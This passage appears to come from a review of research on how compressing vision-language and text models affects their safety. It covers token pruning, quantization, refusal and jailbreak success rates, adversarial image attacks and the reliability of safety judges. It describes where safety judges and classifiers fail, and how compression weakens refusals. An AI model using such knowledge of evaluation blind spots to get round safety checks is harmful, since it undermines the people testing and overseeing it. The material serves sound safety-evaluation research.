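OOD-VTP raised the average RAR by 13.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 9.0 for LLaVA-OneVision. The four ordinary methods changed Qwen's average by at most 2.3 points, although FastV's average changed little only because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. Their effects on LLaVA-OneVision were larger, ranging from a 3.7-point loss to a 5.8-point gain. The gain came from average pooling, which raised HOR by the same amount, nearly as much as OOD-VTP did. So a method designed only to save computation can improve safety, though this result comes from one method on one model.

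Loss of ability is less likely to explain a higher RAR than a lower ASR. A model that misreads a request is unlikely to apologise for declining it, and the judge should give its response a 0. Reading scores also support this. Qwen's score on OCRBench, which tests reading in images, fell from 861 to 753 out of 1,000 when 75% of the image tokens were discarded. With only 25% discarded, it was still 855, yet the RAR on SafeBench rose from 19.0% to 25.5%. In one example, the pruned model named the forgery requested in the image and declined to help, so it had evidently read the request.

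Safety also depended on which tokens were pruned. Pruning the tokens closest to the text made the model less safe, and random pruning gave results in between.

OOD-VTP also made attacks that alter an image pixel by pixel less successful. Without pruning, these attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL on 58% to 66% of requests, depending on how much the attacker could change the image. With OOD-VTP, they succeeded on 12% to 32%, even when the attacker knew the pruning rule and optimised the image against it. All the rates are multiples of 2%, so the test probably used only about 50 requests.

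In another experiment, the researchers used images that an attacker had optimised on a different model. OOD-VTP and ordinary FastV both reduced the ASR from 11% to 0% on one set of requests. Pruning may only have disrupted the altered pattern, in which case the result is weak evidence about requests in plain, readable images.

### Dependence on the layer and the benchmark

Before the main tests, Gu and colleagues tried each of the three pruning ratios at every layer of the model, which gives 84 settings for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL. For each benchmark, they chose the setting that did best on the validation items, about 30% of the data, and applied it to the test items. Keeping these sets separate guards against fitting the test items, but the setting is still tuned to one benchmark's format, and a developer can't know in advance what format harmful requests will take.

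For LLaVA-OneVision, the test may have included the validation items. Its rates on SafeBench and HADES are multiples of 1/500 and 1/750, and the full datasets contain 500 and 750 items, respectively.

The researchers also pruned at layer 14 regardless of the benchmark, which is a fairer test:

| RAR | Baseline | Layer 14 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, SafeBench | 19.00% | 30.50% | 31.50% |
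| Qwen2.5-VL, MM-SafetyBench | 33.65% | 35.58% | 39.50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, SafeBench | 16.40% | 26.40% | 30.00% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MM-SafetyBench | 23.33% | 25.24% | 31.43% |

The fixed layer kept most of the gain on SafeBench but only about a quarter to a third of it on MM-SafetyBench. The paper gives no fixed-layer result for HADES, where Qwen's RAR rose from 8.5% to 30.0%, accounting for more than half of its average gain. If layer 14 made no difference on HADES, Qwen's average gain would be 4.5 points instead of 13.3.

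The RAR may also overstate the improvement on HADES. By HOR, Qwen declined or redirected 61% of those requests before pruning and 72% afterwards, a gain about half as large as the one measured by RAR. Some of the extra refusals counted by RAR are probably for requests that the baseline also refused, but in different words.

The layers where pruning worked best don't fit the proposed explanation well. Gu and colleagues argue that badly matched tokens become recognisable only after several layers have combined information from the text and the image. The SafeBench results are consistent with this, since pruning worked best between layers 13 and 17, but on HADES it worked best for Qwen at layer 2.

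The layer also seems to matter more than the ranking. When the researchers moved FastV from its usual early layer to layers 13 to 17, its RAR on SafeBench rose from 0% to 29.5%, close to the 32.5% for OOD-VTP in the same experiment. One possible reason is that by layer 13 the text tokens already contain the information in the request. Discarding the image tokens at that point would leave the language model working mostly from text, which its safety training covered. In the study's examples, OOD-VTP removed many of the tokens that showed the harmful words, as expected under this explanation. But no experiment distinguishes this explanation from the one based on badly matched tokens.

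The evidence also has a gap on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Qwen's score on MME, a test of general ability with images, stayed about the same (2,295 before pruning and 2,302 after), but MME doesn't contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

OOD-VTP is also a fairly weak defence by itself. AdaShield, which adds a protective prompt, raised the RAR on SafeBench to 72.0%, and combining the two raised it to 93.8%, with a somewhat lower MME score. The best result for this view therefore comes from a method designed and tuned for safety, so a developer who prunes tokens only for speed can't count on the same benefit.

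### Why two studies of token pruning disagree

In the ICML 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, selective pruning made a VLM comply with more harmful requests. Both studies used the FigStep dataset and MM-SafetyBench, but almost everything else differed:

| | Wang and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | Qwen2.5-VL (2025), LLaVA-OneVision (2024) |
| Pruning rules | Six selective methods designed for speed | OOD-VTP, designed for safety, and four methods designed for speed |
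| Main metric | ASR | Refusals (RAR and HOR) |
| Judges | GPT-4o mini, phrase search, Llama Guard | Phrase search, GPT-5 mini |

The studies have no model or pruning method in common, so neither is a failed replication of the other. Their metrics could also support opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a baseline refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests, misreads 40 and complies with 40. If pruning helps it focus on the request, the pruned version might refuse 30, misread 15 and comply with 55. One study would correctly report a refusal rate 10 points higher, and the other an ASR 15 points higher.

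The difference in models could also matter, since LLaVA-1.5 has little safety training. To test this, researchers would have to run the same pruning methods on both models and use the same judge to count refusals, harmful responses and misread requests separately.

### Quantization of CLIP and of text-only models

Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues (2024) found in *You Never Know* that quantizing CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, caused no consistent change in social bias. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2026) reports that quantizing CLIP can improve its accuracy and tolerance of noisy images. But CLIP doesn't write responses, so it can't refuse anything. A VLM with a more reliable encoder might interpret a harmful image more accurately and then either refuse or comply.

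Studies of text-only models do measure harmful responses, but their results are mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, January 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, who found that moderate quantization could make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, while excessive quantization made it more vulnerable.

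Belkhiter and colleagues, also in 2024, found that quantization with GPTQ or AWQ could protect against transferred attacks, which an attacker develops on one model and reuses on another, but made direct attacks more successful. Rounding the weights may stop a transferred prompt from working without making the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. The review concludes that quantization with further training tends to weaken safety, and that the evidence on quantization without further training is inconclusive.

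Al Hakim and colleagues then ran their own tests on three text-only models from 2024, each quantized with five methods to four or eight bits. One of the 15 versions, Gemma with SmoothQuant, produced only invalid or irrelevant text. The judges nevertheless gave it an ASR of 100% on two tests, and the researchers excluded it from their analysis. The table shows how the other 14 differed from their baselines:

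| Test | Change in percentage points | Safer | Same | Less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, ASR | −1.0 to +2.7 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Do-Not-Answer, ASR | −0.5 to +2.9 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| MultiJail in English, safe responses | −4.6 to +1.3 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| MultiJail in Korean, safe responses | −8.4 to +0.5 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| MultiJail in Arabic, safe responses | −16.5 to +1.7 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The English results mostly support the view that quantization leaves safety intact, with changes of less than three points on the first two tests. The Korean and Arabic results don't, although the MultiJail judge had a separate category for invalid text, so some of the lost safe responses may have become unusable rather than harmful. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization generally compromises safety. The changes are generally in that direction, but most of those in English are small.

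The same study also contains an apparent improvement in safety. The researchers kept the 60% of weights that scored highest for fairness and safety at 16 bits and quantized the rest with AWQ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe responses rose from 15% to 66% in Korean and from 32% to 89% in Arabic, compared with the unquantized model. Protecting weights can only preserve what the baseline already does, so either rounding the other 40% made the model much safer or something else differed between the two runs. Until the cause is known, this result should not count as evidence that quantization improves safety.

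### Different methods, different models

The effect of a quantization method also depends on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four methods on two text-only models. For a harder test, they took questions from an existing benchmark, XSafety, and had GPT-4o estimate ten times how likely it was to decline each one. They dropped questions with an average below 50%, then removed poor ones by hand. The resulting dataset, OpenSafetyMini, has 1,067 English prompts. The language model Gemma 2 27B judged the responses:

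| Method | Bits | Safe responses, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe responses, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 16 | 93.06% | 84.82% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.25% | 70.10% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.03% | 77.88% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unquantized, was the safest four-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Its apparent improvement on Llama is a difference of only two responses. The number of bits doesn't determine safety on its own either, since Llama was about as safe with AQLM at two bits as with AWQ at four. So quantization can leave safety intact, but a developer can't assume that a method that preserved safety in one model will preserve it in another.

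Five linguists also labelled responses from some of the Llama versions, with a separate category for gibberish and repeated text. They agreed that QUIK had changed little, rating 90.8% of its responses safe, compared with 90.6% for the baseline. The safe share fell by 11.8 points for QuIP# at two bits, but only about half of that drop came from an increase in unsafe responses (up 6.1 points). Most of the rest came from gibberish or repetition (up 5.6 points).

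At first sight, the strongest result for weight pruning comes from von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, a text-only comparison from 2026. Their safety score is the average of three ratios, each dividing a compressed model's result by its baseline's, so that 100 means no change overall. One part measures resistance to jailbreaks and another the refusal of requests for misuse. The third uses XSTest, the set of harmless questions with alarming words, and a higher score should mean less over-refusal. The pruned versions below have half their weights removed:

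| Model | Method | Safety score | Jailbreak | XSTest | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Baseline | 100 | 86.97 | 57.00 | 86.97 |
| | Wanda | 100.67 | 90.97 | 61.50 | 77.85 |
| | SparseGPT | 100.93 | 87.14 | 63.00 | 80.07 |
| | AWQ | 98.03 | 77.85 | 59.50 | 87.14 |
| | GPTQ | 84.42 | 37.00 | 62.00 | 88.67 |
| | SmoothQuant | 101.90 | 92.36 | 56.50 | 87.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Baseline | 100 | 86.97 | 54.00 | 90.97 |
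| | Wanda | 76.67 | 35.00 | 51.50 | 85.86 |
| | SparseGPT | 78.32 | 35.00 | 56.50 | 81.94 |
| | AWQ | 93.13 | 77.85 | 49.50 | 89.35 |
| | GPTQ | 86.82 | 59.54 | 51.50 | 87.90 |
| | SmoothQuant | 96.33 | 79.50 | 53.50 | 89.61 |

Pruning Llama with Wanda lowered its misuse score by nine points, but the overall score did not fall because scores on the other two parts rose. A model that refuses fewer requests of every kind can lose points on misuse and gain them on XSTest, so averaging the two can hide a change that a safety test should detect.

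The jailbreak scores are also unreliable. The judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak responses, compared with all 13 misuse responses. The same values also recur suspiciously often. For example, three of the four baseline scores for jailbreaks and misuse are 86.97, which may be a copying error.

The misuse scores, if correct, are evidence that quantization left refusals nearly intact in both models but weight pruning did not. Quantization changed the scores by between −3.1 and +1.7 points, while the two pruning methods lowered them by 5 to 9 points.

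von Rad and colleagues also found no correlation between the overall safety score and how much general performance a compressed model retained (ρ = −0.04), though the unreliable jailbreak scores could have hidden one.

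## The view that broken outputs distort the comparison

Compression can damage a model's fluency as well as its safety. A heavily compressed model may repeat one phrase until it reaches the length limit, or produce nonsense. Such text neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it, but many judges can only label it safe or harmful. On this view, part of the reported change in safety is actually a loss of fluency, which counts as added safety or added harm depending on the scoring rule.

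Two text-only studies illustrate how both outcomes can arise with magnitude pruning, an older method that removes the smallest weights whatever their inputs. In *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), heavy pruning brought the toxicity score of responses close to zero, although the output was "not even language". Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. After magnitude pruning removed half of the weights in Llama 2 7B, the ASR on 100 harmful requests rose from 16% to 60%. This method doesn't distinguish broken text from harmful help, so the rise may include both. Chhabra and Khalili left the magnitude-pruned version of Llama 3 8B out of their results because it had lost so much performance.

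### Matched pairs in VLMSafe-420

The main VLM evidence for this view comes from VLMSafe-420, which Elluru and colleagues published in March 2026. It consists of 420 matched benign pairs in 38 categories, such as fraud, weapons and privacy:

| Kind of pair | Number | Harmful item | Matched harmless item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 226 | An image with a harmful request | The same image with a harmless request |
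| Image | 150 | A harmful image with a neutral question | A harmless image with the same question |
| Typographic | 44 | An image containing harmful text | A matched harmless image |

The researchers tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a 2024 VLM, at full precision, with Wanda pruning at four levels, and with NF4 quantization. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each response to a harmful item for refusal and coherence, which gives three outcomes: genuine refusal (a coherent refusal), model failure (incoherent output), and compliance (a coherent harmful response).

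The published rates cover only the harmful half of the pairs. The harmless half was used to study the model's internals, so the results can't show whether a compressed variant also produced broken outputs for harmless requests or refused more of them.

### Three refusal rates from the same responses

The first three columns of figures in the table are the published results. The last two show the refusal rate recalculated, first with failures counted as refusals and then with failures left out.

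| Version | Genuine refusal | Failure | Compliance | Refusal, failures included | Refusal, failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 37.7% | 36.3% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 35.6% | 33.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 43.9% | 28.1% |
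| NF4 | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35.8% | 34.5% |

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 420 for the baseline and 419 for each compressed variant, so each compressed variant seems to be missing one response. The baseline refused 164 requests and complied with 256. The model with half its weights removed gave 92 genuine refusals, 92 failures and 235 compliant responses.

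Of the heavily pruned model's 327 responses that weren't broken, 92 were refusals. That is about 28%, compared with 39% before pruning, which makes the pruned model look much less safe. Compliance alone would suggest that pruning had made the model slightly safer, since the compliance rate fell from 61% to 56%. Counting the broken responses as refusals would suggest the same, since the refusal rate would rise from 39% to 44%.

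The reversal happens only at 50% pruning. With lighter pruning, and with NF4, the model refused less and complied more however the failures are counted. NF4 produced 22 fewer genuine refusals than the baseline but only eight failures, so broken text can explain at most eight of the lost refusals, though the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. The baseline refused only 39% of the time, partly because 150 items pair an image with a neutral question.

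The March abstract emphasised a sharp drop in genuine refusals under pruning. Elluru and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract instead describes "distinct degradations" under pruning and quantization, a description that fits the table better.

### Two definitions of failure

The 28% depends on the definition of failure, and the paper gives two. In the main text, failure means incoherent output, and compliance means a coherent harmful response. In the appendix, a response is a failure only if the judge considers it both a refusal and incoherent. Any response that isn't a refusal counts as compliance there, even if it is incoherent.

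This matters a lot at 50% pruning. Under the appendix's rule, the model gave 184 responses that looked like refusals, and half of them were broken. If half of its 235 other responses were broken too, about 118 coherent harmful responses would remain. The refusal rate among coherent responses would then be 92/210, or 44%, above the baseline's 39%.

Genuine refusals fell from 39% to 22% of all responses under either definition, but the reason is unclear. The pruned model may have produced fewer refusals of any kind, or it may have produced as many as before, with more of them unreadable. Counting broken refusals and broken compliance separately would show which happened, and the judge's two labels are enough to make those counts.

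### The search for refusal components

Elluru and colleagues also tried to find the parts of the model that produce refusals. They used activation patching, which copies a component's internal values from one run of the model into another. One run used the harmless item of a pair and the other used the harmful item, and the researchers measured how much patching shifted the model between words like "Sorry" and words like "Sure". The connector had the largest effect, followed by several attention and feed-forward components in layers 13 to 19. On harmful items, the probability of a refusal word rose from 0.05% at layer 12 to 19.6% by layer 37, while on harmless items it stayed below 2.5%.

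They then pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components. Genuine refusals fell to 32.5%, but pruning ten random sets of the same size gave an average of 32.6%, so damaging the "safety-critical" components reduced refusals no more than damaging randomly chosen ones. Although the connector ranked first, pruning it alone left genuine refusals at 35.8%.

Pruning the 51 lower-ranked components gave the lowest compliance rate in this experiment, 59.7%. It was the only targeted ablation that brought compliance below the baseline's 61.0%, although the paper concludes that targeted ablations reduce harmfulness. It also produced 12.6% failures and only 27.7% genuine refusals, so the lower compliance probably comes from broken output, which is the distortion the benchmark was meant to prevent.

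### Broken text in Qwen3-1.7B

In *Jagged Robustness*, a text-only audit of quantization, broken output may have had the opposite effect. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, 450 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, each preceded by five worked examples. A language model judged whether each response fulfilled the request. The researchers separately checked for repetition and ran other tests, including HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs.

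| Version | Requests fulfilled | Incoherent responses | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model, 16 bits | 56.67% | 3.11% | 41.46% |
| INT8 | 59.78% | 3.78% | 40.85% |
| AWQ | 60.22% | 7.55% | 38.41% |
| INT4 | 77.56% | 42% | 9.15% |

At INT4, fulfilment of unsafe requests rose by 21 percentage points, but the share of incoherent responses also rose by 39 points, and the model lost most of its ability to program. Taken by itself, the rise in fulfilment would look like a severe loss of safety.

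The repetition test counts 3-grams, which are sequences of three consecutive words:

R = (all 3-grams − different 3-grams) / all 3-grams.

A response counts as incoherent if R is above 30%. The text "I can help you I can help you I can help you" has 12 words and ten 3-grams, but only four distinct ones ("I can help", "can help you", "help you I" and "you I can"), so R is (10 − 4)/10 = 60% and the text counts as incoherent. "I can help you bake a loaf of bread" has seven 3-grams, all distinct, so R is 0.

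In the paper's example, the INT4 model responded to a request for an insult by repeating variations of a sentence about "insinuating". The response contained no usable insult. The researchers don't say how the judge labelled it, or how many of the responses that fulfilled a request were also incoherent.

The published rates nevertheless imply a minimum overlap between fulfilled and incoherent responses. At INT4, 77.56% of the 450 responses is 349 fulfilled requests, and 42% is 189 incoherent responses. These add up to 538, which is 88 more than 450. If both rates come from the same responses, the judge must have counted at least 88 incoherent ones as fulfilling an unsafe request.

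Coherent harmful help therefore rose by at most 4.4 points, far less than 21, and may have fallen by a large amount. Only 261 of the 450 INT4 responses passed the repetition test, so at most 58.0% could be both coherent and harmful, compared with at least 53.6% for the baseline. Among coherent responses alone, however, the harmful share is at least 61.3% for INT4 and at most 58.5% for the baseline. The model may have become both less fluent and slightly more likely to give harmful help when coherent.

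These bounds depend on the repetition test identifying broken outputs correctly. The test misses nonsense that doesn't repeat, and it can flag a response that gives complete instructions before it starts looping. Repeated wording in a long list may also raise R, although the test flagged only 3% of the baseline's responses.

Unusual-looking text can also lead a classifier to label a safe response harmful. Von Rad and colleagues show a text-only model's refusal to list harmful pranks, written with digits in place of some letters, as the user had asked. A human reader labelled it safe, but the classifier labelled it harmful. The most extreme case is the quantized Gemma that Al Hakim and colleagues excluded, which had an ASR of 100%.

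### When filtering raises the harmful-response rate

Removing broken text before scoring can also raise the harmful-response rate. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied text-only models that apply one block of weights several times in a row. Running fewer loops saves computation and damages fluency in a similar way to compression, though it isn't compression in the sense used here because the weights don't change. For comparison, they removed whole layers from ordinary models.

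They dropped a response if more than 25% of its 3-grams repeated earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. The table shows how dropping these responses changed the harmful-response rate in five cases.

| Text-only model | Reduction | Responses kept | Harmful, all responses | Harmful, coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 of 4 loops | 99.2% | 20.8% | 20.5% |
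| Ouro-1.4B | 1 of 4 loops | 58.5% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 of 4 loops | 37.7% | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| Huginn-0125 | 2 of 32 loops | 16.2% | 38.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 of 28 layers removed | 35.0% | 7.3% | 14.3% |

For Ouro-1.4B at one loop, the judge labelled 91 of 260 responses harmful, but 50 of those 91 were broken, so leaving out broken responses lowered the harmful rate. For Huginn at two loops, the judge had labelled most of the broken responses harmless, so leaving them out raised the rate to 90.5%. That figure covers only the 42 remaining responses, a small and probably unusual group. Azizi and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions from cases where the filter removes most of the responses.

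Qwen3-1.7B shows a reversal much like the one in VLMSafe-420. The full model gave harmful help with about 9% of the requests, whether all responses are counted or only coherent ones. With two layers removed, it looks safer across all responses (7.3%) but less safe among coherent ones (14.3%).

When Azizi and colleagues kept only a quarter of the layers, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of 120 school maths problems. Yet 81.5% of its responses to harmful requests passed the filter, and 95.3% of those were labelled "refusal". Of its coherent responses to harmless requests, 99.4% were also labelled "refusal". The researchers describe the model as neither refusing nor helping. Testing it on harmless requests clearly revealed a problem that a repetition filter alone would have missed.

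### Safety losses in fluent models

Broken output doesn't explain every loss of safety. With Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at half its loops, almost all responses passed the filter and the model kept 89% of its accuracy on the maths problems, but its harmful-response rate rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

The evidence for quantization is less clear. The text-only versions that Kadadekar called hidden-danger refused less but kept their quality scores. Those scores come from a separate set of tasks, however, so they don't show that the responses to harmful requests were coherent. Prompt formats may also have differed. In two quantized versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality collapsed along with refusals, so broken text could account for part of the drop in refusals.

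This objection also applies to the weight-pruning results that Li and colleagues reported for six VLMs, because their classifier didn't check whether outputs were coherent. Widespread incoherence is unlikely in Qwen2.5-VL, which kept nearly all its utility, but is a more serious concern in Qwen2-VL with 60% of its weights removed, which lost much of its general ability.

### Rules for scoring incoherent output

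Researchers can treat incoherent output in four ways, and each answers a different question. This table applies them to VLMSafe-420, using the definitions from the paper's main text:

| Rule | Rate | Baseline | Wanda, 50% | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it separately | Genuine refusals / all responses | 39.0% | 22.0% | How often does the user get a clear refusal? |
| Exclude it | Genuine refusals / coherent responses | 39.0% | 28.1% | How often does the model refuse when it writes coherently? |
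| Count it as safe | (Refusals + failures) / all responses | 39.0% | 43.9% | How often does the user get no usable harmful help? |
| Count it as harmful | (Compliance + failures) / all responses | 61.0% | 78.0% | How often does the user get no clear refusal? |

Counting broken outputs separately preserves the most information, since readers can calculate the other rates from the three shares. Ren and colleagues did something similar with their instruction non-following rate. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) uses a four-point scale with separate scores for refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance and full compliance. Misunderstanding covers both off-task and incoherent responses. Combining them is convenient for measuring attacks, but a study of compression would need to split them, because a model that misread an image has a different fault from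 one that can't produce coherent text.

The category is also hard to apply. Three judges labelled each response in that study, and about two thirds of their disagreements were over whether a response was a misunderstanding. When no label had a majority, the researchers took the lowest score, which favours refusal. This gives a cautious estimate of how well an attack works, but in a compression study it would make a variant with many ambiguous responses look safer.

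A separate count of broken responses has to come from the same responses as the safety score. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a report on small VLMs, tests for endless repetition on 395 ordinary prompts and for safety on 288 harmful ones. Reporting both results is useful, but a model that repeats itself only on harmful requests would pass the repetition test, and its broken responses could still affect its safety score.

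Excluding incoherent output is a suitable way to test whether a model's caution has changed, but, like excluding misread requests, it may leave the two rates covering different requests. Suppose 50 of 100 harmful requests are blatant and 50 are subtle. The baseline refuses all the blatant ones and ten of the subtle ones, for a refusal rate of 60%. Its compressed variant writes nonsense in response to 30 of the blatant requests but otherwise makes the same decisions. The variant's refusal rate among coherent responses is 30/70, or 43%, although it is no less cautious than the baseline, which also refused 30 of those 70 requests.

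The published results for VLMSafe-420 don't allow a comparison on only the requests that both models answered coherently. If all the broken outputs at 50% pruning were on requests the baseline had refused, the baseline's refusal rate on the remaining requests would be about 22%, lower than the pruned model's 28%. If they were all on requests the baseline had complied with, its refusal rate would be about 50%. The pruned model could therefore be either more or less cautious than the baseline.

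Counting incoherent output as safe is reasonable when estimating how much usable harmful help a model gives, but that doesn't justify calling it a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a text-only study, checked 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to provide a usable answer. Because a model may be vague on purpose, generic answers may not be failures, and excluding them lowers the 51.5% to 34.5%.

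Counting incoherent output as harmful is hard to justify except as a worst case, but searching for refusal phrases does this by default. The 60% that Chhabra and Khalili reported for Llama 2 is an example.

### The reply that broken models do less harm

Defenders of the simpler scores can reasonably reply that a model that can't write coherent instructions can't help much with a crime. If a safety test is meant to estimate harm, the heavily pruned LLaVA did improve, because coherent harmful responses fell from 61.0% to at most 56.1% of the total. Why the model failed to help makes no difference to a potential victim. Qwen3-1.7B at INT4 would likewise be little help to someone writing malware, given its HumanEval score of 9%.

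Damage to a model can make its answers less harmful even when the text remains readable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), another text-only study, describes pruned models that kept the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but replaced the useful details with vague or evasive content. Such text would pass a repetition test, and a judge that looked mainly at its format might call it harmful. However, the pruning in that study appears to have targeted harmful output, and there is little reason to expect ordinary compression, which has no such target, to remove dangerous details in particular.

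The reply is weaker for a user who can try again. Suppose the pruned LLaVA fails at random, and a user retries each request once if the response is broken. If the second attempts have the same chances as the first, the model complies with 56.1% of the requests on the first attempt and another 0.22 × 56.1% = 12.3% on the second. The total is 68.4%, well above the baseline's 61.0%. If the model breaks down on the same requests every time, retrying doesn't help the user. Running each request several times would show which is the case.

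A developer also has little reason to release a model that answers a fifth of requests with nonsense. People are likely to use the variants that remain fluent, such as LLaVA with NF4 or with 30% of its weights removed. The reply is little reassurance about these variants, because fewer than 4% of their responses were failures and both complied with more harmful requests than the baseline did.

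## How far the judges can be trusted

Every rate in a comparison of compressed models comes from a judge, so it includes the judge's mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a judge misses one harmful response in ten and wrongly labels one harmless response in five as harmful.

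An inaccurate judge can still support a fair comparison if it errs equally often on the baseline and the compressed variant. But compression changes the text the judge has to label, and some text is harder to label, so the error rates may differ.

### Three kinds of judge

The judge that takes the least computation is a search for refusal phrases. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) counts a response as a refusal if its first sentence contains any of 35 phrases, including "illegal", "can't" and "Hello!". A response that opens with "Hello!" counts as a refusal whatever follows, and so does one whose first sentence warns that something is illegal, even if the rest explains how to do it. The search also misses real refusals, including one printed in the paper as an example, which begins "I won't write" and has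 none of the 35 phrases in its first sentence. It also can't distinguish a polite non-answer from harmful help.

Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and BeaverDam-7B are trained on examples labelled by people or other models. They are less easily misled by an opening apology, but they can react to vocabulary instead of meaning. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave general advice on setting up a profile on an adult platform, including privacy settings and community rules. The human annotators found nothing harmful in it, but all three classifiers in the study flagged it. In another example, Llama 3.2 Vision wrote a cheerful post for music fans that promoted the Tide Pod Challenge, in which people bite into laundry detergent capsules. Two of the three classifiers missed it, and BeaverDam-7B gave it a harm score of 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1.

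A prompted language model can follow written rules for difficult cases. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, which Tan and colleagues reprint, a disclaimer doesn't make an otherwise useful answer a refusal. In MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 similar rules so that disclaimers, fictional settings and academic language would not lower the score of a harmful response. The labels still depend on how well the judge applies these rules. Vague responses are especially difficult to judge because a list of generic steps looks helpful even when it contains nothing useful. The ICML 2026 study of token pruning counted such a list, the combat-vehicle response, as a successful attack.

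The categories overlap in practice. HarmBench's judge, for example, is a trained classifier that also receives written rules, one of which excludes vague or very short responses.

When a VLM describes a harmful picture instead of answering the question, a phrase search finds no refusal, and a classifier may react to the words for what the picture shows. Whether the description is harmful depends on what it adds to the picture. MMJailBench handles one such case by having GPT-5 label a response as a misunderstanding of the task if it only transcribes the image.

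The other problem is that many judges never see the image. Suppose a user asks "How should I cook this?" with a photograph of an edible mushroom, and then asks the same question with a photograph of a poisonous one. If the model gives the same recipe both times, a text-only judge has to give both responses the same label, which will be wrong for one of them.

Tan and colleagues gave their judges a written version of the user's goal instead of the image. This works well when a sentence can express the harm. It is less useful for testing whether the model recognised what was in the picture. A compressed variant that mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one might give a dangerous recipe with no sign of danger in the text.

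### Checks against human labels

Tan and colleagues also compared their judges with people. Eight trained annotators labelled 2,869 responses from 20 VLMs. Two annotators read each response, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.751. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

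If two annotators agree on 90% of responses and would agree on 60% by chance, for example, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The table compares the three classifiers and their majority vote with the final human labels. A false alarm is a harmless response that the judge labels harmful, and a miss is a harmful response that it labels harmless.

| Judge | False alarms, harmful prompts | Misses, harmful prompts | False alarms, harmless prompts | Misses, harmless prompts |
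|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 8.9% | 16.5% | 43.7% | 33.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.0% | 24.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| BeaverDam-7B | 10.8% | 18.9% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote | 10.0% | 18.3% | 23.4% | 42.2% |

On harmful prompts, the majority vote missed nearly a fifth of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier alone made fewer errors of both kinds. If the three classifiers erred independently, a majority would wrongly flag only about 3% of harmless responses. They evidently tend to be wrong about the same responses, so agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

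The judges did much worse on the harmless prompts, which touched on sensitive topics. Annotators found 45 of 1,435 responses harmful, while the judges' majority vote flagged 352, of which only about 26 were truly harmful. The miss rates in the last column are imprecise because they are based on the same 45 responses.

The paper's text counts refusals as harmless responses when calculating these rates, but the caption of the error table excludes them. The total of 352 fits only if refusals are included. The 2,869 responses also probably cover only about 20 different requests, because the results section refers to ten harmless prompts and the harmful half is about the same size.

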